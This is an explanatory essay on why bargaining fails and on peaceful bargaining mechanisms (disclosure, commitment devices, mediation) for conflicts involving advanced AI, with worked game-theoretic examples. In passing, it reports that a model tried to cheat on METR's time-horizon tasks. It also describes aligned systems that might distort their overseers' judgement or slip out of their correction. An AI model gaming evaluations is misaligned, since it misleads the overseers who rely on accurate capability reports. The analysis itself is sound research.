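# Bargaining failure and peaceful bargaining mechanisms for conflicts involving advanced AI

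## Why parties fight when a settlement would leave both better off

A bargaining failure occurs when parties fight over something they could have divided in a way that each would have preferred to the fight. War is the example political scientists study most. Another is a lawsuit that goes to trial when both sides would have saved money by settling. A costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some settlement that was available.

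Advanced AI may change both the stakes of bargaining and the remedies for its failure. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable, and that machines may differ from people in how well they can commit themselves, modify themselves and predict one another. The parties may be states or companies that rely on advanced AI, AI systems that face each other, or humans who face AI systems. Much the same basic theory applies to all of them, since it requires only that the parties want different things and can hurt each other. The available remedies differ considerably, because an AI system could perhaps let a rival inspect how it reasons, which a government cannot do.

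### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon gave this puzzle its usual form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Everybody knows that wars are costly, so he asks what prevents two rational states from agreeing beforehand on a deal that avoids the cost.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p and B takes everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A from the fighting and B loses c_B. So A can expect p − c_A from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. If a peaceful split gives A the share x and B the rest, A prefers it to war when x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it to war when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This interval is called the bargaining range,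 and it is never empty as long as fighting causes any loss.

If A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 is better than war for both sides. This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two costs, because peace lets the parties share what war would have destroyed. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 as they like, or either can make both pay $20 to fight for all of it, with even odds. The fight is worth $30 to each, so in whole dollars, every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both.

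In this model, each side's cost of fighting is a fraction of what winning the whole prize would be worth to that side. A cost of 0.1 is a tenth of that value, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if fighting would do it little damage.

Several familiar explanations of war therefore explain less than they seem to. One is that the attacker expected to gain from it. In the worked case, A does expect to gain, since war is worth 0.5 to it and surrender is worth nothing, but A would do better with a peaceful 0.6, which B would gladly give it. Fearon raises the same objection to the argument from anarchy, which holds that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them. The lack of such a government makes force possible, but it does not explain why anyone would choose an option that wastes part of the prize.

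The result rests on three assumptions. First, the sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. When both are optimistic, each may reject splits inside the true range. Second, each side must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds this plausible for most leaders, because one who loved such gambles would eventually gamble away the state, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. If the sides dislike risk, the range is wider and exists even when fighting itself harms neither side. Third, the prize must be divisible enough that some available split falls inside the range.

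Fearon also treats each side as a single actor who bears the losses from its own decisions. He sets aside cases where leaders gain from war while soldiers and citizens suffer, though he says in a footnote that he thinks such cases are very important in practice. This omission could matter quite a lot for a company or government that sends AI systems to fight on its behalf.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

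In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs in Clifton's agenda, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting therefore leaves a player better off by 1, whatever the other player does.

Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would still be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Economists call an outcome efficient when no Pareto improvement on it remains, so a conflict is by definition inefficient if a settlement would leave both parties better off.

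Talking does not help much here, because a player who promises to cooperate gains 1 by breaking the promise. A bare promise is therefore not a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that the other side has good reason to expect will be carried out. A credible but unconditional promise would be unwise, because the other player could then defect at no risk. The players need a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simple example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which is to cooperate if and only if the other player has committed to this same strategy. If both players adopt it, both cooperate and each loses 1. Neither can gain by withdrawing, because the other would then defect and the player who withdrew would lose at least 2.

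The other game is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, nothing happens. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 each. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, each drives on with probability one tenth, so they crash once in a hundred meetings on average. The drivers can therefore crash even in equilibrium, and they may crash far more often if they have different equilibria in mind.

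### What can go wrong

Fearon's own answer to his puzzle consists of two causes that he finds convincing, private information and the inability to commit, and a third, indivisible prizes, that he finds logically possible but weak. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, extend it for the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their full list appears in one part of that series, by Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

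Private information is what one side knows, and the other does not, about its own strength, costs or willingness to fight. If A thinks B will probably give way, A may rationally press its demands and accept some risk of war, and sometimes A will have misjudged B. Ignorance alone does not explain war, because B could tell A the truth. Something must stop B from doing so, or stop A from believing it. Fearon argues that this obstacle is the incentive to bluff, since weak states would like to pass for strong ones.

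A commitment problem arises when a settlement both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. The usual political example is a rising power that cannot commit to acting moderately once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's main causes to a race for superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more dangerous, because it gives a rival a reason to strike before the leader reaches superintelligence.

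Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne, or a holy site that may be worth nothing in halves. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can pay each other off, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, or link one dispute to another. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Clifton's agenda, building on an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell, describes a more elaborate lottery, in which two countries that trust the same war simulator let a single draw from it decide who gets the territory. With the numbers used above, A's chance in the draw is worth 0.6 and B's is worth 0.4, against 0.5 and 0.3 for a real war. So an indivisible prize leads to conflict only where the parties have no lottery they can use. But the loser of the draw still has an army, and unless something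 holds the loser to the result, the problem becomes one of commitment.

Miscoordination can cause bargaining to fail even when the parties have no private information and can make fully binding commitments. Suppose, in the worked case, that A has irrevocably committed to accept no less than 0.65 and B to accept no less than 0.45. Each demand alone falls within the bargaining range, but together they total 1.1, and there is only 1 to divide. Such incompatible commitments can arise when each side has to choose its demand before it knows the other's.

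Finally, the parties may have preferences that make conflict less costly to them. In the extreme case, a party likes no settlement better than fighting. The conflict is then not costly in the sense defined above, because no settlement would please everyone more, so Clifton leaves such preferences off the formal list. Milder versions shrink the range of acceptable settlements, which makes every other cause more dangerous. If B's pleasure in A's losses offsets 0.08 of B's 0.1 cost of fighting, the range in the worked case runs from 0.5 to 0.62 instead of from 0.5 to 0.7. A taste for risk has a similar effect.

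### How complete the list is

Clifton and his co-authors believe that the list is exhaustive apart from a few implausible cases. The argument is informal and works by elimination.

Kalai and colleagues published a theorem in 2010 that applies to games in which nobody has secrets. If the players can make conditional commitments and can randomise together, for instance by tossing a coin that both can see, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if such a game has only wasteful equilibria, the players either cannot commit or lack a lottery they would need. When players have secrets, the rational gamble described above is another possible cause, but again only if they cannot or will not disclose what they know. These explanations cover every game that has no efficient equilibrium.

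In the remaining games, an efficient equilibrium exists but the players do not reach it. They may settle into a worse equilibrium, as when two hunters who could catch a stag together each hunt hare alone because neither expects the other to turn up. Or they may not be in equilibrium at all because they guessed wrongly about each other's strategies, as when both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve. The main case left over is a player who refuses to cooperate for fear of meeting someone who specifically punishes cooperators. Clifton grants that rationality does not rule this out, but considers it implausible.

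The process of elimination looks sound within its limits, but the list is complete partly because "miscoordination" is so broad. It covers nearly every case in which rational players have mistaken expectations about one another, so putting a case in this category explains little about what happens in it. The list also covers only parties who maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Clifton's agenda itself warns that AI systems may not behave this way if they have humans in the loop or have learned many rules of thumb in training.

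Gartzke raises a different objection in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that once they hold, whether a given dispute ends in war is partly chance. The conditions therefore cannot fully explain why a particular war happened. If he is right, nobody should expect to identify a particular war that a remedy prevented. A remedy can still make war less likely, which is most of what one would want from it when a conflict might be catastrophic.

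### Why capable and aligned AI systems might still fight

One optimistic view is that very capable AI systems would overcome these obstacles to settlement. Clifton and colleagues call it the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", a name they credit to Allan Dafoe. For example, an AI system could let a rival examine a copy of it until the rival was satisfied about its intentions, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

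Clifton's doubts are largely about timing. Systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Even if they could build a more transparent successor, the work might take so long that whoever stopped to do it would fall fatally behind. Some limits on inspection may also be permanent, because the only way to learn how hard a vast and complicated system would fight may be to run a simulation that takes enormous resources.

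Better tools for commitment can also do harm. A party whose threats have become more credible may make more of them, and it will end up carrying out some of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that credible commitments allow several parties to lock in incompatible demands. Greater capability may therefore reduce conflict when it is extremely high but fail to do so at intermediate levels.

An intent-aligned AI system tries to do what its overseers want, so two such systems with rival overseers inherit the rivalry. Each can serve its side faithfully and still end up in a fight that neither side's overseers would have chosen. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning the systems does not sufficiently address this risk, and that developers cannot safely leave the solution to the systems themselves. Clifton and colleagues describe some ways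 such a fight could come about: developers may lock in a design that cannot disclose information or make commitments; the systems may unintentionally distort the judgement of the people they advise; or a catastrophe may leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

An aligned system would presumably often ask before doing anything irreversible, which is a real safeguard where there is time to ask and the overseers understand the answer. Clifton and colleagues concede that few people dispute that such conflicts are possible, and that the disagreement is about how likely and how large they are. Their series describes the ways such conflicts could happen but leaves open how likely they are.

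### Peaceful bargaining mechanisms

The term "peaceful bargaining mechanism" comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2009) applies it to crises between states. Each state has a type t, which represents everything it privately knows about its strength or its costs. A mechanism consists of three functions of the two states' types: the probability of war, and the value of the settlement to each state if there is no war. Fey and Ramsay call a mechanism peaceful if the probability of war is zero for every possible pair of types.

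Peace would be easy to achieve if a court could enforce the settlement. Fey and Ramsay assume that none can, so either side may walk out and attack at any moment. They therefore require a settlement to give each state at least what it would expect from war, given everything it has learned about its opponent during the talks. They call this condition war consistency. Whether any peaceful mechanism can meet it depends on what the states are unsure about. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* finds uncertainty about strength much harder to overcome than uncertainty about costs.

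Clifton's agenda adapted the idea of a peaceful mechanism to AI and broadened it. One edition uses the term "peaceful bargaining strategies"; another uses "mechanisms" and credits the term to Fey and Ramsay. Both terms mean a set of strategies, one for each player, that does not lead to destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that do. This broader family includes surrogate goals, which give an agent something harmless for others to threaten. They leave the chance that somebody carries out a threat roughly unchanged, but are meant to make the result harmless. "Peaceful mechanism" is best reserved for the strict sense, in which the probability of war is zero, and "peaceful bargaining mechanism" for the whole family.

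The usefulness of each mechanism in this family depends on the assumptions it requires, whether anyone has built or tested a version of it, and whether the parties would adopt it voluntarily, since nobody can make them.

The war simulator illustrates these obstacles, since it works only if both countries trust it and the loser then hands over the territory. In the worked example, each side gains 0.1 by agreeing to use it. But a government that believes the simulator underrates its army has reason to refuse, and that belief may rest on weapons it wants to keep secret. The Mafia lotteries suggest that people have used random draws to avoid wars, though no simulator set the odds.

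## How private information leads to conflict

Two sides may both know that a bargaining range exists without knowing where it ends. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and both know this. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A believes B's reduction is 0.05 with probability q and 0.35 otherwise. War is therefore worth 0.4 to A. It is worth 0.45 to B if B's reduction is 0.05, and 0.15 if it is 0.35.

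### The safe offer and the greedy offer

A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights, accepting if it is indifferent. If A offers 0.45, B accepts whatever its cost, and A keeps 0.55. If A offers 0.15, B accepts only if its cost is high. A then keeps 0.85 with probability 1 − q and gets a war worth 0.4 with probability q, for an average of 0.85 − 0.45q. A gains nothing from an offer between the two, because a low-cost B would still fight and a high-cost B would have accepted less.

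The greedy offer gives A more on average whenever q is below 2/3. If q is 0.6, A gets an average of 0.58 from the greedy offer and 0.55 from the safe one. A rational A would therefore make the greedy offer, accepting a 60% risk of war for an average gain of 0.03. Because A cannot see B's cost, whether war breaks out is a matter of chance from A's perspective, much as Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term*.

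If B's cost is high, the greedy offer saves A 0.3, the difference between B's two possible costs. If B's cost is low, the greedy offer loses A 0.15, the two sides' combined cost of war. A is therefore more willing to make the greedy offer when the combined cost is low. If fighting cost A 0.4 instead of 0.1, A would make the greedy offer only when q was below 0.4.

Fearon derived this trade-off from a model in which A seizes some of the prize and B decides whether to fight for it. The more A seizes, the greater the risk of war. He used this result to argue against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In the example above, A and B may fight even though they agree exactly on their relative strength.

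A may not be able to avoid the gamble by starting low and raising its offer until B accepts. If B accepts a modest offer early, it shows that its cost is high, and A can then make a worse offer. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, calls this a ratchet effect. In his model, a government bargaining with a rebel group cannot promise to keep to an accepted offer, which can ruin its attempts to find out which rebels are weak.

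### Why B cannot simply announce its costs

B could tell A that its cost is low. But if A believed this and offered 0.45 to any B that said so, a high-cost B would say so too, and would gain 0.3 by lying. A therefore learns nothing from the statement. Fearon proves more generally that, in his model, if announcements cost nothing and A does not pick its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

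His main historical case is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, because the Germans knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

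A signal conveys a state's resolve only if sending it has a downside that would deter a less resolved state. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Even these signals would fail in the worked example, because A never offers a low-cost B more than 0.45. B can get that much by fighting, so it gains nothing by proving its resolve. A state will send such a signal only if it expects to receive some share of what both sides save by avoiding war.

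Some signals also increase the risk of war. Mobilisation is a convincing sign of resolve largely because it may lead to war, which a resolved state fears less than an unresolved one. States may even fight one opponent to impress others, which is how some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam. Bold action is also not always a reliable sign of resolve. Schram and Kenkel, in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, study nuclear crises that can escalate on their own, and find that more resolved states may choose less risky measures when their resolve also makes them more willing to compete at lower levels of conflict.

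However, talk can sometimes be informative even when it carries no direct penalty. In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010), a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also build arms, find new allies or strike first. Ordinary diplomatic statements in this model can change what a state believes about its adversary's intentions. Presumably this is because a threat may provoke a damaging reaction, which gives a state with little at stake a reason not to make one.

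Strength can be even harder to reveal than resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia refused because it thought Japan was too weak to fight. Fearon points out that the Japanese could not just announce how good their army was, since the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have convinced the Russians, but it would have made the plan less likely to work.

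### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a crude way to bargain, and counter-offers, sealed bids or an arbitrator might do better. Fey and Ramsay found a way to assess all such procedures at once. They require only that agreement be voluntary, so that either state can still choose war.

Their method relies on a standard result in economics called the revelation principle. Each state could tell a neutral party its type (its private strength or cost), and that party would then bargain for it exactly as a state of that type would have done. If the state was already bargaining as well as it could, it would gain nothing by lying, because a lie would only make the neutral party bargain as some other type would, which the state could have done itself. Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if honest reporting is every type's best choice. Any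 outcome of a bargaining procedure is therefore also the outcome of some incentive-compatible scheme, so if no incentive-compatible scheme can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can.

Suppose a scheme guarantees peace. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a state's type affects only what it would get from a war, so if there are no wars, every type ranks the possible settlements in the same way. Each type will then make whichever report brings the best settlement on average, which means honesty is optimal only if all reports bring the same average settlement. The strongest type on each side, the one that expects most from a war, must also be willing to accept that average settlement. A guaranteed peace must therefore give every type, however weak, as much as it takes to satisfy the strongest.

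If the sides are unsure only about each other's costs of war, a peaceful settlement is easy to arrange. Each side gets a share equal to its known chance of winning, and both prefer this to fighting at the same odds and bearing the costs. In the worked example, an arbitrator would propose half each. A would get 0.5 instead of 0.4 from war, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.45 or 0.15, depending on its costs.

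A might not agree to an arbitrator. With the right to make the only offer, A can be sure of 0.55, and if q is 0.6 it can expect 0.58. Fey and Ramsay's conditions let a state refuse a settlement and fight, but they leave to later research whether a state would choose the peaceful procedure over one that suits it better. They also show that more resolved states do better than less resolved ones only under procedures that carry some risk of war. So a government that believes it is unusually determined may think a guaranteed peace would waste its main advantage.

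### Why doubt about strength is worse

Fey and Ramsay illustrate uncertainty about costs with Britain in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. They illustrate uncertainty about strength with the 1973 war, when nobody questioned that Israel would fight if attacked, but Egypt and Syria were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise war on two fronts.

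Suppose that each side is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and knows only its own type. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equally matched sides have even odds. A strong side does not know which type of opponent it faces, so it expects to win with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. War is worth 0.7 to it, minus the resources it loses by fighting.

To guarantee peace, a settlement must satisfy both a strong A and a strong B. Together they expect 1.4 from war minus their two costs, and there is only 1 to divide, so the costs must add up to at least 0.4, or 0.2 each if they are equal. If the total is lower, no procedure that requires voluntary agreement can rule out war.

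Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. An arbitrator who knew whether each side was strong or weak could avoid war by giving two sides of equal strength half each, and giving a strong side facing a weak one 0.8, which is what it could expect from war. But if the arbitrator has to ask the sides how strong they are, a weak side gains 0.3 by claiming to be strong, because it gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.5 instead of 0.2 against a strong one. It will therefore lie unless a claim of strength carries some risk of war, and sides that really are strong then have to run that risk too.

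Uncertainty about the costs of war is easier to deal with than uncertainty about strength. When only the costs are uncertain, both sides agree on the odds, so their chances of winning add up to 1. Any costs of war, however small, then make the two sides' combined expected payoff from fighting less than the value of what they are dividing, so a settlement can give each side at least what it expects from war. When strength is uncertain, the chances of winning that the strongest type on each side expects add up to more than 1, and a settlement can satisfy both types only if the combined costs of war are at least as large as the excess.

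The costs of war are measured as fractions of the prize's value, so they shrink as the stakes grow. If leaders believed that the winner of a contest over advanced AI would dominate the world, even a very destructive war might cost them less than 0.2 of the prize.

An outsider with enough money could make up the shortfall. With costs of 0.1 each, a subsidy of 0.2 would give both sides the 0.6 that a strong type demands. But in some cases the subsidy would have to be nearly as large as the whole prize, and it is hard to think who would pay that to two great powers. Penalties are politically easier to arrange, but they do not help. Fey and Ramsay (2009) considered letting a third party take part of the prize to discourage weak states from posing as strong ones. They proved that this never makes peace possible where it was impossible before, because it leaves even less to satisfy strong states.

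The choice of procedure can still matter. In a 2003 model by William Reed, which Fey and Ramsay re-examine, only B knows A's chance of winning, and A makes a single offer. Suppose A's chance is equally likely to be any value from 0.3 to 0.7. A's offer is then sure to keep the peace only if the two sides' costs of war total at least 0.4, whereas the best possible procedure guarantees peace with a total of only 0.2. If the total is between 0.2 and 0.4, A's offer could lead to a war that the best procedure would prevent.

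### How far the assumptions hold

The results about strength assume that both sides start from the same beliefs about how likely each type is, agree on the odds for every pairing of types, and know each other's costs. The Effective Altruism Foundation edition of Clifton's agenda questions all three assumptions. If the parties disagree about the odds, it is unclear how they would bargain, and trying to settle the odds first might only give them something else to bargain over. They could defer to a mediator they both trust, but they would first have to agree on one. Costs are probably private as well, and Fey and Ramsay leave to further research the case where both strength and costs are uncertain.

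The economist John Harsanyi gave the usual defence of shared starting beliefs, arguing that rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusions. Fearon accepts this argument. If analysts in two states study the same facts about a complicated technology and reach different forecasts, he attributes the difference to the limits of their reasoning and does not count it as a rational cause of war. This is a reasonable definition, but it excludes a kind of disagreement that seems especially likely with advanced AI, since there is no record of past wars between states that had it.

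This kind of disagreement can easily eliminate the bargaining range. In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, two people who are both sure of winning will each refuse anything under $80. But two pessimists will settle more easily than two people who judge the odds correctly, so the disagreement makes peace harder only when the mistakes are optimistic.

The results also depend on either side being able to start a war alone. In an earlier model, from 2007, Fey and Ramsay found that rational states with private information about their chances would never fight, but in that model a war required both sides' consent. Slantchev and Tarar reply that such models cannot be used to study crisis bargaining. Their criticism does not apply to the later results. Letting either side start a war alone looks like the right assumption for most conflicts, since an attacker doesn't need the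 other side's consent.

Perhaps the theorem's most important limit is that it shows when no procedure can eliminate the risk of war, but not how low a good procedure could bring that risk. For anyone designing a procedure, the difference between a 1% risk and a 60% risk matters more than whether the risk can be zero.

### Whether AI makes strength harder to judge

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides might go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its adversary had already broken into its computer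 systems. Like Japan's war plan, such an advantage is very hard to use in bargaining, because the victim would repair the breach as soon as it learned of it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellite images and other public data give a fair idea of a rival's data centre capacity, but that it is far harder to tell which algorithms run there. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside a rival's leading project could provide much of the missing information.

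Capability is hard to measure even with a developer's cooperation. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11 hours when METR counted them as failures, which is its usual practice, 71 hours when it discarded them (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It based its view of the model partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, which a rival government would not usually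 get.

Uncertainty about AI capabilities can lead to war when one side knows much more than the other, or when each reads ambiguous results in its own favour. The spread from 11 to 270 hours is not direct evidence of that danger, because a time horizon does not measure military strength. The uncertainty is also mostly not private information, since OpenAI may not have known the true figure either. Two sides that are equally ignorant, and know it, can still agree on the odds and settle. A government that reads the results in its own favour, counting its own model at 270 hours and its rival's at 11, is making a mistake that Fearon's strict definition of rationality excludes, though real governments could easily make it. People who face an AI system directly may misjudge its strength for similar reasons.

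Resolve may also be harder to judge when AI systems themselves do the bargaining. The Effective Altruism Foundation edition of the agenda mentions that AI systems lack the credible signs of intention that people have evolved, such as visible anger.

There are also serious reasons to think AI could make such conflict less likely. Rendall and colleagues allow that very capable AI could supply information, help to monitor arms control agreements and suffer less from the emotions and mental limits that lead people to miscalculate. The earlier example suggests how much even imperfect intelligence could help. Suppose that better intelligence uncovered most of what each side was hiding, so that the remaining secrets shifted the odds between a strong and a weak side only to 60–40. A strong side would then expect to win with probability 0.55 instead of 0.7, and the cost of war needed to guarantee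 peace would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 for each side.

Better information does need to reach both sides, however. In 1904 Japan's intelligence service was far better than Russia's, and Fearon lists what it learned as one reason the two governments disagreed so badly about who would win. AI that improved only one side's information could widen the disagreement in the same way, unless that side could prove what it knew. Even when both sides have accurate information, a state that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more inclined to attack.

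## Disclosure and mediation as remedies for private information

Economists call disclosure verifiable if a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. For example, a weak state can claim to be strong, but it cannot show inspectors an army it does not have. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that when disclosure is verifiable, having the option to disclose may be enough to lead all parties to reveal their private information.

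### Why silence gives a weak side away

Suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and only B knows which. Any settlement gives B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would estimate 0.5, so a B whose chance is 0.6 or 0.7 gains by proving it. A then knows that a silent B has a chance of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and lowers its estimate to 0.4. A B at 0.5 now gains by disclosing too, which lowers the estimate for a silent B to 0.35, so a B at 0.4 also discloses. Only a B at 0.3 gains nothing by disclosing, so A can infer its chance from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

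Unravelling can stop early if A is unsure whether B can prove anything, because B may then be silent for reasons unrelated to weakness. It can also stop early if disclosure is expensive, or if B gains nothing when A's estimate improves. B gains nothing if A makes the only offer and always offers exactly what B could get by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses relationships like this, in which the recipient of evidence would use it to push the other party down to the least it will accept. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence does worse than it would with no evidence to show.

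Genuine evidence can also mislead. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a party that publicly commits to one test, but can then run more tests in secret and publish only the results it likes. The party can't persuade its audience as well as it could with the public test alone if the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests it can run and the party would gain by picking among the results. This seems to be an obstacle for AI developers, who run many of their evaluations in private, because a rival that sees one impressive result can't tell how many poor ones the developer left out.

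### When proof exposes a weak point

The failure that matters most for war occurs when evidence of B's strength would also show A how to hurt B. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one. If A makes a single offer, its best offer is 0.2. A weak B accepts this and a strong B fights, so A gets 0.5 on average. Offering 0.6 would avoid war but leave A with 0.4.

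B also has a weak point at one of two sites. If A launched a surprise attack on the right site, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.15. If A attacked the wrong site, A would lose 0.2. As long as A has to guess, it expects to lose 0.05 by attacking, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who came to assess B's army would also find the weak point. A strong B that let them in would receive an offer of 0.6 and then lose 0.15 to the surprise attack, leaving it with 0.45. It can get 0.6 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting. So the two sides go to war even though B could have proved its strength at any time.

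*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives this example with different notation and no numbers, adapting it from Slantchev and Tarar. Clifton points out that unravelling would work here if B could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, though it may be hard to limit what inspectors learn.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

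B could safely let the inspectors in if A made a binding commitment not to exploit what they found. In Clifton's version, B discloses everything on condition that A makes this commitment, and the two sides then settle the dispute by a lottery in which B's chance of winning equals its true chance of winning a war. If B is strong, the lottery is worth 0.7 to B and 0.3 to A, while a war would be worth 0.6 to B and 0.2 to A.

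DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the idea. Each side first learns its own type. All sides then simultaneously submit what the paper calls commitment devices. A device is a binding rule that takes the other sides' devices as input and determines who learns its owner's type and what the owner then does. The sides also see a random signal that they all trust, so they can draw lots. They then disclose or withhold their types and act as their devices dictate.

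In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, each device discloses its owner's type to any side that has submitted the matching device. If all the devices match, the sides carry out a plan that can depend on everything they have disclosed. If one side submits something else, the others hold its payoff as low as they can and withhold their types from it, because knowing them might help it get around the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the sides can reach any feasible outcome that gives each type at least what it could expect under such punishment, including efficient outcomes, in which nobody fights a costly war.

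Fey and Ramsay's limits don't apply to the theorem because a weak side can no longer pass for a strong one, so the sides can split the prize according to their real strengths.

This remedy assumes that the sides start from the same beliefs about how likely each type is, can prove their types, can read each other's devices, and trust that the devices bind. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has this degree of transparency and commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a version that uses programs that can simulate each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that those programs must see each other's randomisation probabilities and can follow only a restricted range of policies.

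Even parties that met all these conditions would still have to agree on which efficient outcome to aim for. In the worked example, a lottery at the true odds gives A an average of 0.5, the same as its greedy offer, so A has no reason to switch. If B instead received 0.65 when strong and 0.25 when weak, A would average 0.55 and everyone would be better off. But many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and A and B would rank them differently. The theorem therefore establishes only that peace is possible between such parties, not that they would achieve it.

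### What a mediator does with confidential reports

Parties that cannot prove their claims may still be willing to tell a third party things they would not tell each other. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who meets each side privately, hears an unverifiable claim about its strength, and then proposes a settlement that either side can reject.

Their formulas apply to the earlier example in which a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, equally matched sides have even odds, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose each side is strong with probability two thirds. If the sides exchange no information, the risk of war is at least 67%. If they announce their strength directly to each other, the best equilibrium in which both tell the truth has a 40% risk. The best mediator reduces it to 33%, using these rules:

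| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes half each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.8 for the strong side five times in six, and half each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes half each one time in four, and otherwise quits, after which they fight |

The risk that the mediator will quit deters weak sides from claiming to be strong. The mediator also sometimes proposes an equal split between a strong side and a weak one, which keeps the strong side from learning that its opponent is weak. Under the mediator's rules, a strong side offered half faces a weak opponent with a one in four chance. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to it on average, so it is willing to accept half. In direct talks, it would know when its opponent was weak and would then insist on 0.8.

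A weak side therefore loses less by admitting its weakness to a mediator than to its enemy, so a smaller threat of war is enough to keep it honest. Two strong sides have to fight 75% of the time with a mediator, compared with 90% in direct talks.

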